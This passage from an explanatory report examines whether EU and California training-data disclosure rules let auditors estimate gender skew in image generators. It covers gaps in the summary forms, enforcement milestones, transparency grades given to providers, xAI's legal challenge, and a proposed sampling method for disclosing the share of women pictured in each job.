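The form also leaves out several steps that can create a skew. Providers must describe how they remove illegal content, but not how they select data to make a model more capable, which would include many quality filters. The section on synthetic data excludes AI-written image captions, so a developer could replace all of its captions with AI-written ones without reporting it there. This is a serious gap for studying bias, because the share of women a model learns for "engineer" depends on which captions mention gender.

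The most useful item is a list of the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content supplied (a smaller share for small companies). An auditor could visit those sites and count how many of the engineers pictured are women. Suppose the listed domains supplied 80% of a model's pictures of engineers, and 20% of the engineers on them were women. The share in the full collection could be anywhere from 16% to 36%, and the developer's filters may then have changed it.

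In its summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources", but doesn't name domains. OpenAI reports that the data contains more than a billion images, including images of people, but gives no demographic characteristics.

Compliance with the EU's requirement to publish summaries of training content has improved since early 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five documents by January, one of which Microsoft hadn't labelled as a summary. None came from OpenAI or Google. On August 2, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the requirement with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Days later, the AI Accountability Lab counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed,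 20 still missing* (2026). On August 24, the office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

By December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab thought were missing one. Those 46 include Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the model that drew women in 94% of its images of an unspecified person. Providers of models that reached the EU market before August 2, 2025, such as 4o image generation, have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

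The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Among image generators, GPT Images 2.0 got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Midjourney's models got a D and a D+, and Bria 3.2 got a B+ and an A+. These grades measure how well a company completed the form, and Blankvoort and colleagues note that the form requires relatively little for licensed data, the only kind Bria trained on. A company can therefore get an A+ without disclosing anything about the people in its pictures, such as how many are women.

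### What does California require?

California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI released since 2022, so it applies to older image generators than the EU rule has so far. The text of the law, archived in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists 12 items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (in general ranges), and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data.

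None of the 12 items covers who appears in the pictures. A developer must describe the types of labels in a labelled dataset, so a company that labelled its pictures by gender would have to disclose that, but not how many pictures carried each label. Under the item on cleaning, a developer might disclose that it filtered out sexual images, but not whether the filter removed more pictures of women than of men.

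The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that AB 2013 specifies no penalties, and thought it unclear whether a description as general as "a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and gave no details of particular datasets, PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure groups data across all its systems, so readers can't tell which data trained the image generators.

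xAI has sued to overturn the law. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it while the case proceeds. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, so the law remains in force. California argues that the summaries help people assess where a system's biases might come from. Descriptions this general can suggest places to look, but an auditor couldn't estimate the share of women among a model's training pictures of engineers from them.

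xAI objects that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. A developer could publish the figures an auditor needs without naming a source. For each of a hundred jobs, it could take 500 training pictures whose captions name the job but no gender, and report the share of women, with the same count for the data before filtering. With 500 pictures, the margin of error would be at most about four percentage points.
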